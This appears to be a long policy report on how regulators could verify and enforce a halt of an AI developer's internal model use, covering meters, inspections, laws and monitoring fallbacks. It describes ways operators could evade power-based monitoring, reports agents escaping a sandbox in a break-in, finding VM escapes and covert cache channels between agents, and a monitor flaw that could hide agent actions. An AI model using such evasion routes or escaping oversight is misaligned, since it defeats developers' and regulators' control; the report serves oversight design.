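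A developer doesn't need to disguise internal use, because all four methods treat ordinary inference as permitted or harmless. Bulk evaluations are an exception. They send large batches of prompts through a model at regular intervals, which can look like training on a building's meter. An observer might then detect internal use but mistake it for a breach of a training halt.

The operator can also interfere with the recordings of permitted work that are used to set the alarm threshold. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the recorded windows would exceed it. If the operator secretly trains a model for about 5% of the recording time, the threshold rises to the level that training produces. Adding 18 windows of training to 340 of permitted work completely hid one type of disguised run, without increasing alarms on permitted work.

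Current probes would be more useful if the order required chips to sit idle. A monitor trained only on text generation signaled an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so idling is easy to tell apart from text generation. But a developer under an internal-use halt would probably use the freed chips to serve customers.

Measuring heat does little to help outsiders distinguish training from internal use. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so a thermal camera can give a rough idea of total activity. But chips and cooling systems warm up and cool down slowly, which blurs the one-second rhythm that makes training recognisable.

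### Network traffic

Traffic between chips inside a server is a weak guide to whether they are doing training or inference, because both divide a large model among several chips that must communicate. Scher and Thiergart make this point in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). They are also sceptical of counting the chips in each job, because an operator can split a large job into small ones that look harmless.

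They describe a stricter arrangement in which one set of chips holds a model's early layers and another holds the later ones. Special network equipment would let data pass forwards but not backwards. This would block training, which must send information about errors back through the layers, although it is unclear how easily an operator could cheat. Internal use would continue normally because it needs only the forward calculation.

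A tap at the edge of a cluster could reveal more about what the cluster is used for. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a secure gateway that records a cluster's traffic for later checks. If each request carried a reliable account identity, investigators could separate staff requests from customer requests. The design is still schematic, and it has two gaps as a way to verify that internal use has stopped. An agent and the model it calls may run in the same cluster, so their messages would never cross the edge. Staff could also send requests through an outside company, making those requests look like a customer's.

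Encryption also limits observers without the keys to seeing the amount and timing of the data. Investigators would need access to the contents or to trustworthy records of who made each request. Either would expose confidential customer data unless the checking system kept it private.

### Rerunning sampled computations

Baker and colleagues also consider checking work by redoing part of it. The operator logs its jobs and makes the stored inputs available. Investigators rerun randomly chosen entries on chips they trust and compare the results. They then check whether the total computing work in the log accounts for what physical sensors recorded.

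The sample size is calculated the same way as in tests of a stop system. If 1% of the entries are false, 300 random picks have a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. Small differences in how chips round numbers can change a model's answers, so investigators need a way to tell whether a changed answer comes from ordinary variation or from a different model or prompt. They also have to watch for data designed to pass the check.

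Rerunning a request can confirm which model produced an answer, but not that the request came from a customer, because an engineer's request with a customer's label would give the same result. It also can't find requests that the operator left out of the log. Detecting those depends on adding up the computing work accurately enough to notice that some is missing.

### Inspectors and staff

On-site inspectors can run checks that aren't possible with outside instruments. They can compare running engines with the developer's register, look at which weights are in memory, and send a request from a staff account to see whether the engine rejects it. That last test is the most direct check on a halt that stops internal use but lets customers keep using the model.

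An inspection covers only the places and times the inspectors choose or the developer allows. Staff could unload a model before a planned visit and load it again in minutes. Unannounced visits reduce this problem, and permanent sensors reduce it further. But Gargiulo and Kulp think outside probes would probably require the regulator to monitor the site continuously and in person. Inspectors would also see valuable code and data, which gives developers a reason to restrict access.

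Employees know why they are using a model, so they can supply information that the instruments don't. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but the programmes' success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is then 87% if 100 people know (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), but only 18% if ten do.

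Staff reports are therefore most useful for detecting widespread use, such as hundreds of engineers continuing to run their coding agents. They are less reliable when only a small trusted group uses the model, which is the most important case for fears about a secret seizure of power. Assuming that staff decide independently whether to report may also overstate the chance that someone will, since a threat from management can silence everyone at once. Interviews might reveal inconsistencies, but only if investigators can choose whom to question and the accomplices can't lie convincingly.

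### Finding a hidden 5%

Suppose customers use 60% of a developer's fleet at night and 90% in the afternoon, while internal use takes a steady 5%. Total use then varies between 65% and 95%. If a meter reads 80%, customers may be using all of that, or they may be using 75% and the developer the other 5%. An outsider can't tell which without separate information about customer use.

A sudden stop would be easier to see. Suppose the customer load follows a smooth daily curve:

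C(t) = 75 + 15 sin(2πt / 24)

Here C is the percentage of the fleet in use by customers and t is the time in hours. The fastest ordinary change is 15 × 2π / 24, or about 3.9 percentage points an hour (0.065 points a minute). Ending all internal use within a minute would remove five points, about 76 times the fastest ordinary change in a minute. But the drop would quickly disappear if customers received the freed chips. The developer could also restart its agents gradually over two hours, and the increase would look like the usual morning rise in demand.

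Comparing longer periods helps only if demand is stable. If the daily average normally varies by three points, the difference between two weekly averages has a standard error of 3 × √(2/7), or 1.6 points. A five-point drop would stand out if the chips stayed idle, but new customers, a price change or a product launch could hide it or cause a similar change.

An outsider could instead measure customer use from audited bills, estimate the energy it needs and subtract that from the total energy used. If customers use 75% of the fleet and internal use takes 5%, a 6.7% error in the estimate is as large as all internal use. Such an error is easy to make, because energy use depends on prompt length, chip settings and how many requests each engine handles together.

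Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a power meter could miss when an operator deliberately exploits this uncertainty. The limit is the smaller of two quantities:

β(h) = min[s × h + b, (1 − h) × γ]

Here h is the share of capacity that declared work uses. The first quantity is the amount of hidden work that uncertainty about energy use could conceal. Its slope s reflects how much the energy per declared operation can vary, relative to the energy per hidden operation, and b reflects uncertainty about the machine's other power use. The second quantity is the spare capacity, where γ is the speed of hidden work relative to declared work.

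Their measurements on Nvidia A100 chips give s ≈ 1.4, b ≈ 0.2 and γ = 1 when hidden work uses the same number format as declared work. At the afternoon peak, h is 0.9, so uncertainty about energy could conceal hidden work equal to 146% of capacity, but only 10% of the fleet is spare. The power meter therefore puts no tighter limit on hidden work than the size of the fleet already does.

Hidden work can also use a number format that runs faster and needs less energy. In the worst case, this raises the upper limit on hidden work to 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared format. In the most restricted case that Kimpson and colleagues considered, which includes rerunning declared work under observed conditions, the limit falls to 5.9%, still slightly more than the internal use in the example. These upper limits are based on single A100s, an older chip, so a typical operator may not be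 able to hide that much.

Total network traffic is also a poor guide to internal use. A model may write 30,000 tokens of reasoning and send a customer only the final 300, so the amount of text leaving a cluster is a poor measure of how much computation the chips did. Internal agents may send nothing outside. A low ratio of traffic to power use might make an observer suspicious, but a popular reasoning product could also produce one.

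### What invited outsiders have seen

Instruments reveal little about purpose, so the best outside evidence so far comes from people whom the developers let in. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This let outsiders study models before or without a public release, but a developer can grant access to a model without showing everywhere it runs.

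METR and Redwood Research had deeper access to OpenAI's systems between 21 July and 11 August, for a pilot review they published on 22 October. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that they found several weaknesses in the monitoring system and estimated that it could cover only 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5.

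After three weeks of unusually deep access, the estimate still spans 19 percentage points. Confirming that a halted model receives no internal requests would require a much more exact count. The public also saw less than the researchers did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood published a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. They could not disclose anything it removed on their own.

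In September, Anthropic pledged more lasting access through embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working within a developer. Sam Altman matched the pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes his promise of "employee-like access". The agreements that OpenAI signed with Apollo Research and three other organisations on 16 November are much narrower.

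Apollo's six researchers can examine code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that their access covers only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. The company can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, though not simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence that is made public.

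Restrictions on talking to staff matter especially for checking internal use. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the US broadcaster NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to speak to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo's researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

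thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. They may still suit the evaluators' current tasks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes work on covert behaviour by models, training, monitoring and the quality of safety tests. None of these tasks is to confirm that a model is off.

An evaluator checking that internal use had stopped would need the full list of engines, the request logs, and permission to test staff accounts without warning and question any employee. The evaluator would need this access for as long as the halt lasted, since the developer could restart the model once the evaluator left.

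## Which laws reach a model used only inside its developer

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to report on the risks of internal use. These laws are enforced through fines, not orders to stop. The European Commission can have a model taken off the EU market, but it is unclear whether this power covers a model that no one outside the company has used. A bill in the US Congress would let the homeland security secretary order a developer to stop inference.

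### Reporting duties in three states

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Because this threshold is based on computation, a distilled model could fall below it and still be nearly as capable as the original. Most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

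SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, so a developer doesn't have to publish the law's transparency report while only its own staff use the model. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 US and EU legal texts in 2025 and found that "deploy" could usually be interpreted more broadly than public or commercial release. SB 53's definition rules out that interpretation, but the law covers internal use separately. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which has to address extensive internal use and the danger that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

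The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* impose similar duties. The Illinois law began as SB 315, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft. The Illinois audit rule and the 2028 date in the table come from an earlier version of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

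| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework due in 2028 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
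| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The public will not see the summaries. California lawmakers removed internal-use assessments from SB 53's public disclosure rules and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the state legislature. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the summaries are also confidential in Illinois.

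The summaries may also arrive late. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it. If a developer reports every 91 days and internal use begins at a random point in that cycle, the chance that a report falls due within those 42 days is 42/91, or 46%, so the state would more likely than not receive its first summary after the announcement.

Incident reports are faster but cover few incidents. Under SB 53, a critical incident requires death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage), or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The last category excludes evaluations designed to produce such deception. That exclusion might not apply to the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an evaluation that OpenAI designed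 to test hacking, not deception of its own staff. A regulator would still have to show deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk.

The New York and Illinois laws come closest to a ban on internal use. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement, and operating a model includes using it internally. However, New York's statement mainly lists owners, addresses and contacts, and the law doesn't let the state reject it on the ground that the model is dangerous. New York's penalty for not filing is any unpaid fees plus $1,000 a day, which is less than the combined daily cost of agent inference for two median OpenAI researchers.

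California and New York can also fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. A company that promised to stop internal use under certain conditions could face a penalty if it continued. But the company writes the promise and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

### The EU's power over models on the market

Under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, most duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market. A provider does this when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even for free. Supplying a model includes giving online access to it as well as offering it for download.

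Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory introduction, says that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk, the category for the most capable models, should always be subject to the relevant duties. It also excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

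These statements can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, the act does not cover a model that was never supplied to anyone in the EU, however dangerous it is. Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, and all three measures assume that the provider has supplied it. On the broad reading, "always" takes priority for models with systemic risk. A model that writes much of a company's production code may also be essential to its products, and using it for everyday engineering is more than research.

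The narrow interpretation fits Article 93's market measures better. The broad one is more persuasive for the part of the article that lets the Commission require measures to reduce risk after an evaluation raises serious concern. Those measures could in principle include limits on internal use, but the Commission would first have to establish that the act covers the model. Even if a model is already on sale, withdrawing it from the EU market would not by itself stop staff in California from using it.

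The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has used them, because its AI Office does not publish that information. The Next Web reports that it is unsettled whether the duty to report serious incidents covered the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI said the main model involved had never been placed on the market. OpenAI has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which requires plans and risk reports for internal use, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

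### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require developers to maintain the technical ability to stop a model's inference, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the secretary could order a developer to take any of these steps.

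The department would also have to consider rules for milder responses, such as slowing inference, reducing a model's computing power, suspending the model or moving work to an earlier version. The bill doesn't list slowing a model among its emergency actions, but it allows any proportionate action. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, confirms that they want the secretary to be able to order a slowdown.

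An order to stop inference could cover internal use, because the bill does not limit such orders to inference for customers. It is less clear whether the bill covers a model that was never released. A "covered technology" is an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. A developer is covered if it operates such a system, offers "such technology" to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

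If "such technology" means the particular model, an unreleased model is exempt because it has no outside users or revenue. If it means covered systems in general, a company like OpenAI qualifies through the products it already sells, and the secretary could act against its unreleased models too. The second interpretation makes more sense, because under the first, a model released in June 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so the secretary could not order it stopped until 2028. The bill requires the department to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment, and the department could resolve the question then.

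The bill's definition of an incident is another obstacle. It includes sabotaging a shutdown, concealment from monitors, pursuing goals the developer did not intend, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. But the event must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether this would exclude the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the bill. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a test. The department could answer that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing".

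The secretary also has to wait for an incident before issuing an emergency order. OpenAI's finding in August that Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability would not have been enough.

Once ordered to act, a developer must preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or similar check. The developer can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime. Defying the order could cost the developer up to $20 million a day. For comparison, Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

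A small violation or technical defect would not count if the developer corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. This could protect a company that missed one checkpoint during an honest search, as OpenAI did in July. It could also give a careless company a reason to search slowly, since the 30 days begin only when it finds the problem.

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee as of 26 November. Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January; otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. In October, Republican Brett Guthrie also backed a kill switch but opposed a moratorium on AI development, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

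Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set federal rules for frontier AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned revision to the bill that would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Most such work happens inside the developer, so the requirement could apply long before a release.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined a stop more precisely. A "full shutdown" meant ending the training of a covered model and the operation of the model and all derivatives under the developer's control. This would have included internal use, because the definition did not depend on who was using the model. The Kill Switch Act doesn't mention derivatives, so a developer could argue that an order against one model doesn't cover its fine-tuned versions.

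### What developers have promised

Developers' own frameworks also focus on release and training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared twelve of them and found that nine had conditions for halting plans to deploy a model and eight had conditions for halting its development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had both. Amazon, Naver and xAI covered only deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only development, and Cohere neither. Anthropic has since replaced the policy included in the comparison.

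A company could keep both kinds of promise by withholding the model from customers and stopping training, and still run its own agents on the finished model.

OpenAI's framework comes closer to covering internal use. It requires safeguards before deployment at its "High" level, and also during development at "Critical", whether or not the company plans a release. This makes internal use conditional on safeguards, as the August restrictions on Astra showed, but does not commit OpenAI to stopping it.

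Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. But its thresholds cover only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, so a model that made AI research dangerously fast would not trigger them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon track models' ability to speed up AI research. Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" for a model that crosses one of its thresholds, but the company decides whether those include stopping internal use.

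### What a stop order would have to specify

The Kill Switch Act would create the power to issue an order but would leave most of the order's terms to the secretary. The following draft assumes that customers keep their access. Its time limits are suggestions.

| Term | Draft wording | Gap if the order omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and descendants | The named model, all its checkpoints and copies, and every model made by changing its weights. Distilled models and successors trained with its help stay off until tests show that they are below a stated level of ability. | Staff switch to a fine-tuned version with another name. |
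| Uses | All inference for the developer or its affiliates, including evaluations, grading, data generation and attempts in RL, on any account or server. | The company stops "deployment" but continues testing, or staff use a customer account. |
| Exemptions | Only the workloads on an attached list, each with a purpose, a computing limit, a responsible person and an end date. | Safety monitoring stops too, or the developer decides for itself what is essential. |
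| Deadline | Refuse requests from all known jobs within one hour, revoke agents' credentials within 24 hours and finish the search within 14 days. Stop any copy found later within an hour. | The developer and the regulator argue about what was practicable while the agents keep working. |
| Evidence | Hand over the register of engines and the request logs within 24 hours, preserve the weights and allow unannounced tests. | The regulator has only the developer's word. |
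| Restart | The order ends after 30 days unless the regulator renews it with reasons, or earlier if an independent assessor confirms that the developer has met the listed conditions. The developer gives 48 hours' notice before restarting. | The developer restarts when it chooses, or a temporary halt has no clear end. |

The order needs several deadlines because the steps take very different amounts of time. An hour is more than enough to stop known jobs, given Control Room's 35 seconds, but OpenAI's search in July took nine days. A one-hour deadline for everything would be impossible to meet, while a 14-day deadline would give known agents two more weeks to run. The Kill Switch Act requires confirmation "as soon as practicable", which avoids an impossible deadline but gives the regulator little to enforce in the first hours.

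Exemptions are the easiest part of the order to abuse. A general exemption for "safety work" would allow useful security tests like those OpenAI's agents ran during its September pause, but it would also let a developer relabel much of its ordinary research, since evaluations and monitoring research improve safety and can also help a company build a more capable model. Exempting only specific, listed workloads would take longer to write into the order, and the regulator would need staff who could judge each request within hours. Some operations may also need temporary exemptions so that cutting off the agents doesn't cause an outage.

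The evidence a law requires should depend on whether it halts all use of the model or only internal use. If every copy must be off, inspectors can treat any response from the model as a violation. If customers keep their access, inspectors also need records of who sent each request. The Kill Switch Act requires an audit but doesn't say what records the developer must keep beforehand, so a regulator may find that the developer never kept the necessary logs.

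Restart conditions should depend on why the regulator ordered the halt. If agents escaped a faulty sandbox, the developer could repair it and let an assessor try to break out. If the model itself tried to get around its limits, a better sandbox would not be enough, and the assessor would have to run the model under an exemption to test whether its behaviour had changed. The order could also allow a gradual restart, first with chat assistants that have no tools and later with agents.

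## What stops working when the agents are switched off

A developer that loses its coding agents can still keep its systems safe, though work will slow down. Losing the models that monitor other models and test the company's defences is riskier, because people have never done that work on the same scale.

### How a developer comes to depend on its agents

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. Until June, the research organisation's agents ran for fewer total hours than its staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for about three times as many hours as the staff worked.

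As agents took over technical support, researchers asked each other for less help. OpenAI reports that daily posts fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for help, and it knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. Some teams' help sessions also shrank. A company can restart those sessions if the engineers who ran them still work there and know the systems. In late 2026 they probably do, since most had done their jobs with little help from agents a year earlier. This advantage won't last as companies hire more researchers. If a company doubles its research staff in two years and nobody leaves, half of its researchers may never have worked there without agents.

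People have never done some of the other tasks. For example, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor examines roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Reading even 50 million at ten minutes each would take more than 200,000 full-time readers. People can't take over that job, so a developer without the monitor would have to run far fewer agents.

### The first hour, day and month

The table assumes that all agents stop at once while customers keep their access. Its entries are inferences from the work agents do now, not observations of a real shutdown.

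| Function | First hour | First day | First month | Human fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Changes stop half-finished | Engineers complete or undo the urgent ones | Less new code, slow repairs to code that few people know | Engineers write by hand |
| Reviewing code | Changes wait for a reviewer | Urgent fixes get less checking | The queue shrinks as fewer changes arrive | A second engineer checks each change |
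| Answering alarms | People receive alarms without a diagnosis | Some faults take days to trace instead of hours | On-call staff tire unless others join them | On-call engineers with written instructions |
| Testing security | Little changes | Unfinished tests stop | More flaws go unnoticed, and approval to restart may be delayed | Staff testers and outside firms |
| Monitoring models | Any agent still running may lose its monitor | Suspicious sessions pile up | Investigations of past activity fall behind | Fixed rules, an older model and people reading samples |

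The danger to code is greatest in the first hour after shutdown. For example, if an agent is switched off after it changes a database's format but before it updates the ten programs that read it, all ten may fail. Developers can avoid this by having agents prepare changes in a separate copy of the code and apply them all together.

Code review may recover within days because the agents also stop producing code to review. Suppose people can review 100 changes a day and engineers write 80 by hand. Reviewers can then keep up with new changes and clear 20 old ones a day. But if the agents left 900 unreviewed changes, clearing them would take 45 days, so it would be better to discard most of them.

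Responding to alarms is harder to postpone. In Anthropic's example of the crashing training jobs, an engineer working with Claude found the cause in about two hours, compared with an estimated two to three days for a person alone. At those rates, a team handling ten such faults a week would need half an engineer's time with agents and four to six engineers without them. This estimate is probably high, because Anthropic chose an impressive example and a halt would also leave fewer jobs that could fail.

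### Models that monitor other models

AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside developers, and they are often built from the developers' own internal models, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* by monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), who work with Apollo Research. An order that stops a model and all its descendants could therefore stop the monitor too.

At OpenAI, small detectors pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimated in August that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers.

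The Next Web points out that OpenAI did not say how much of its work the system covers, so that percentage doesn't show how much of the company's total computing power goes to monitoring. If the system covered half of all inference, monitoring would add 10% to the total. Coverage may also have changed since August. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools.

Stopping the monitors along with the agents could do harm, because a halt may exempt some agents, leave older models in use or allow some training to continue, and those models would still need monitoring. If every agent stopped, the monitors would have no live agents to watch, but investigators might still need AI help to search old records for earlier break-ins, and the company would still have to defend its weights against outside attackers.

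The order in which systems stop also matters. If the monitors stop even a few minutes before the agents, the agents run unwatched at a time when staff are busy with the shutdown. To prevent this, a developer could add a third condition to the check that the inference engine makes before answering an agent:

allow the request = the job is active AND the model is not halted AND the monitor is working

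The monitor's requests would need a separate rule, because otherwise each monitor would need another monitor. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all research requests, and Raj does not mention an exception for monitors. If there is none, the agents and their monitors would lose access together, which is safer than losing only the monitors.

### Can something simpler do the essential part?

A developer may not need its strongest model as a monitor once most agents are off. Suppose agents run n sessions, a share r of them contain a serious violation, and the monitor detects a share d of the violations. The number it misses is:

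missed violations = n × r × (1 − d)

If an older model replaces a monitor that catches 90% of problems, and the number of sessions falls by half, the older model needs to catch only 80% to keep the number of misses the same. This assumes that the remaining sessions are no riskier than those that stopped, but they may well be, since the exempted agents are likely to include those that test security or repair infrastructure.

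An older model is also less likely to share a new fault with the model it monitors. If a model has a hidden goal, a monitor built from the same model may share that goal and ignore the violation. But an older model may fail to recognise a new kind of attack, and there is little basis for predicting how much it would miss. Monika_j and Hobbhahn include trust in the monitors among the claims that evaluators should test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their limits.

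The small detectors take little compute to run, but a detector trained on one model's internal activity will generally not work on another. A developer that keeps an older model for emergencies therefore also has to keep detectors made for it.

Simple software can enforce rules that require no judgement, such as blocking outgoing connections, limiting file transfers and raising an alarm if a halted engine produces any output. These rules work even when nobody can tell what an agent intends. They are less useful for agents that need broad access to do an exempted job, because a harmful command may look much like a legitimate repair.

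People can judge unusual cases, but OpenAI's incidents show the limits of relying on them. In June, on-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue after a security tool had already detected the agents' probing. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, a monitoring model detected that the training run had contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Russian news outlet The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Staff then took about two and a half hours to end the run.

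In both cases, the automated system worked and the human response was wrong or slow. Replacing monitoring models with people would mean relying more on the part that failed. However, a full halt makes the decision easier, because any output from the model breaks the order and staff don't have to work out whether an agent's behaviour is dangerous. People and simple software may be enough for a full halt, but one with many exemptions probably still needs a capable monitoring model.

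### How agents tested OpenAI's defences

During its September pause, OpenAI kept some of its strongest agents running to look for weaknesses in its research environments. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines and hidden channels between agents. A virtual machine is a simulated computer meant to isolate the programs inside it from the real one.

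One hidden channel used the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. One agent could change what was in the cache, and another could measure how long its own data took to load. A slow load could stand for 1 and a fast load for 0. No message crosses the network, so a system that checks only network traffic would miss this channel.

Other weaknesses were in services that OpenAI had deliberately left connected for measurements, logging and authentication. The agents found flaws in "almost every one of these services", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Simple software is therefore not automatically a safe fallback, because agents can escape through the services that record and control them.

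The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew that it created a security risk, but had not released a new version. This suggests that the agents helped by recognising the danger, though human testers might have found the flaw too if they had been looking for it.

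OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that tools built around these models had secured the company "far beyond what we could have unassisted". OpenAI sells access to its models and has not published a comparison with a human team, so his statement is weak evidence of how much people would have missed. Without the agents, the company would probably have had to pause for longer or restart with less testing.

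OpenAI now includes this kind of testing in the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can proceed. A total halt would rule out that evidence unless the order accepted tests by people or another company's model, or exempted a small test in a sealed environment.

The agents that such an exemption keeps running are among the most dangerous, because they are good at hacking and their task is to escape. They also need monitoring, but METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring system that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions.

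### Evidence from partial withdrawals

OpenAI's own restrictions are the closest guide to what a developer loses. When it shut down its training containers on 20 July, the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Between then and 6 August, OpenAI reduced ordinary research with its newest models but kept using them to repair its defences. Most of the computing power for experiments with Astra-class models in that period went to testing safety and security repairs.

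This case shows that a sudden restriction disrupts experiments and that some work can resume once staff adapt. But engineers still had coding agents to help them adapt, and the 11-day September pause, though broader, also left less capable models available. Neither case shows how well OpenAI's staff would cope with no agents at all.

A brief outage of a commercial coding service shows how an interruption affects engineers' output, but not how well they would work without agents for a month. Engineers who expect the service to return within an hour can read, attend a meeting or wait, and they may be able to switch to another company's service. To learn more about a developer's dependence on agents, researchers would need to study longer outages and measure repairs and security as well as the amount of code.

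The US government's phase-out of Claude in 2026 resembles a halt in that an order removed a model staff were already using. But a phase-out gives users time to move their work to another product, while an emergency halt may give them only an hour. Government agencies also don't use Claude to develop its successor. The closest comparison would be an office that had built Claude into its own software and would have to find and replace those connections.

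Skill loss is likely to matter more in a long halt than a short one. An engineer who has mostly supervised agents for six months may still write good code but take longer to find an unfamiliar fault. Regular practice should help, but it can't fully replace knowledge of a system that agents built and no current employee has studied closely.

### Preparing for a stop

Preparation starts with a list of services that can't safely stop. For each one, the developer should record which model it uses, how long it can be off, what replaces it and how long the replacement takes to start. A service needs an exemption only if:

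time to start the replacement > time the service can safely be off

An alarm system that can safely go without agents for an hour needs no exemption if people can take it over in 15 minutes. If they need three hours, the developer can ask for a three-hour exemption while it works on a faster replacement. The times should come from tests, because a team that wants to keep its agents has a reason to overestimate the danger of losing them.

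Reserve staff would cost little for companies of this size. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Holidays and illness raise that to about six. Covering all five functions in the table would take about 30 people, less than 1% of Anthropic's workforce. They could keep essential systems safe but not replace the output of 30,000 agents. They would need their own accounts, current instructions and a way to access the machines without an agent's help.

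A fallback model should be older, less capable and already approved for use during a halt. The developer can test it by replaying recorded incidents and comparing what it detects with what the current monitor detects. It should run on separate engines, so that one fault doesn't disable both. But staff could also use it for ordinary research, so its exemption from the halt should cover only named tasks.

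Rehearsals show whether these plans work. A developer might start by switching off one team's agents for an hour, then extend the test to a full day and the whole company. It could measure how quickly people answer alarms, whether monitors stay on until the last agent stops, and how often staff ask for exemptions. An announced test is safer, but staff may prepare by having agents finish urgent work the day before, so a later test should be unannounced.

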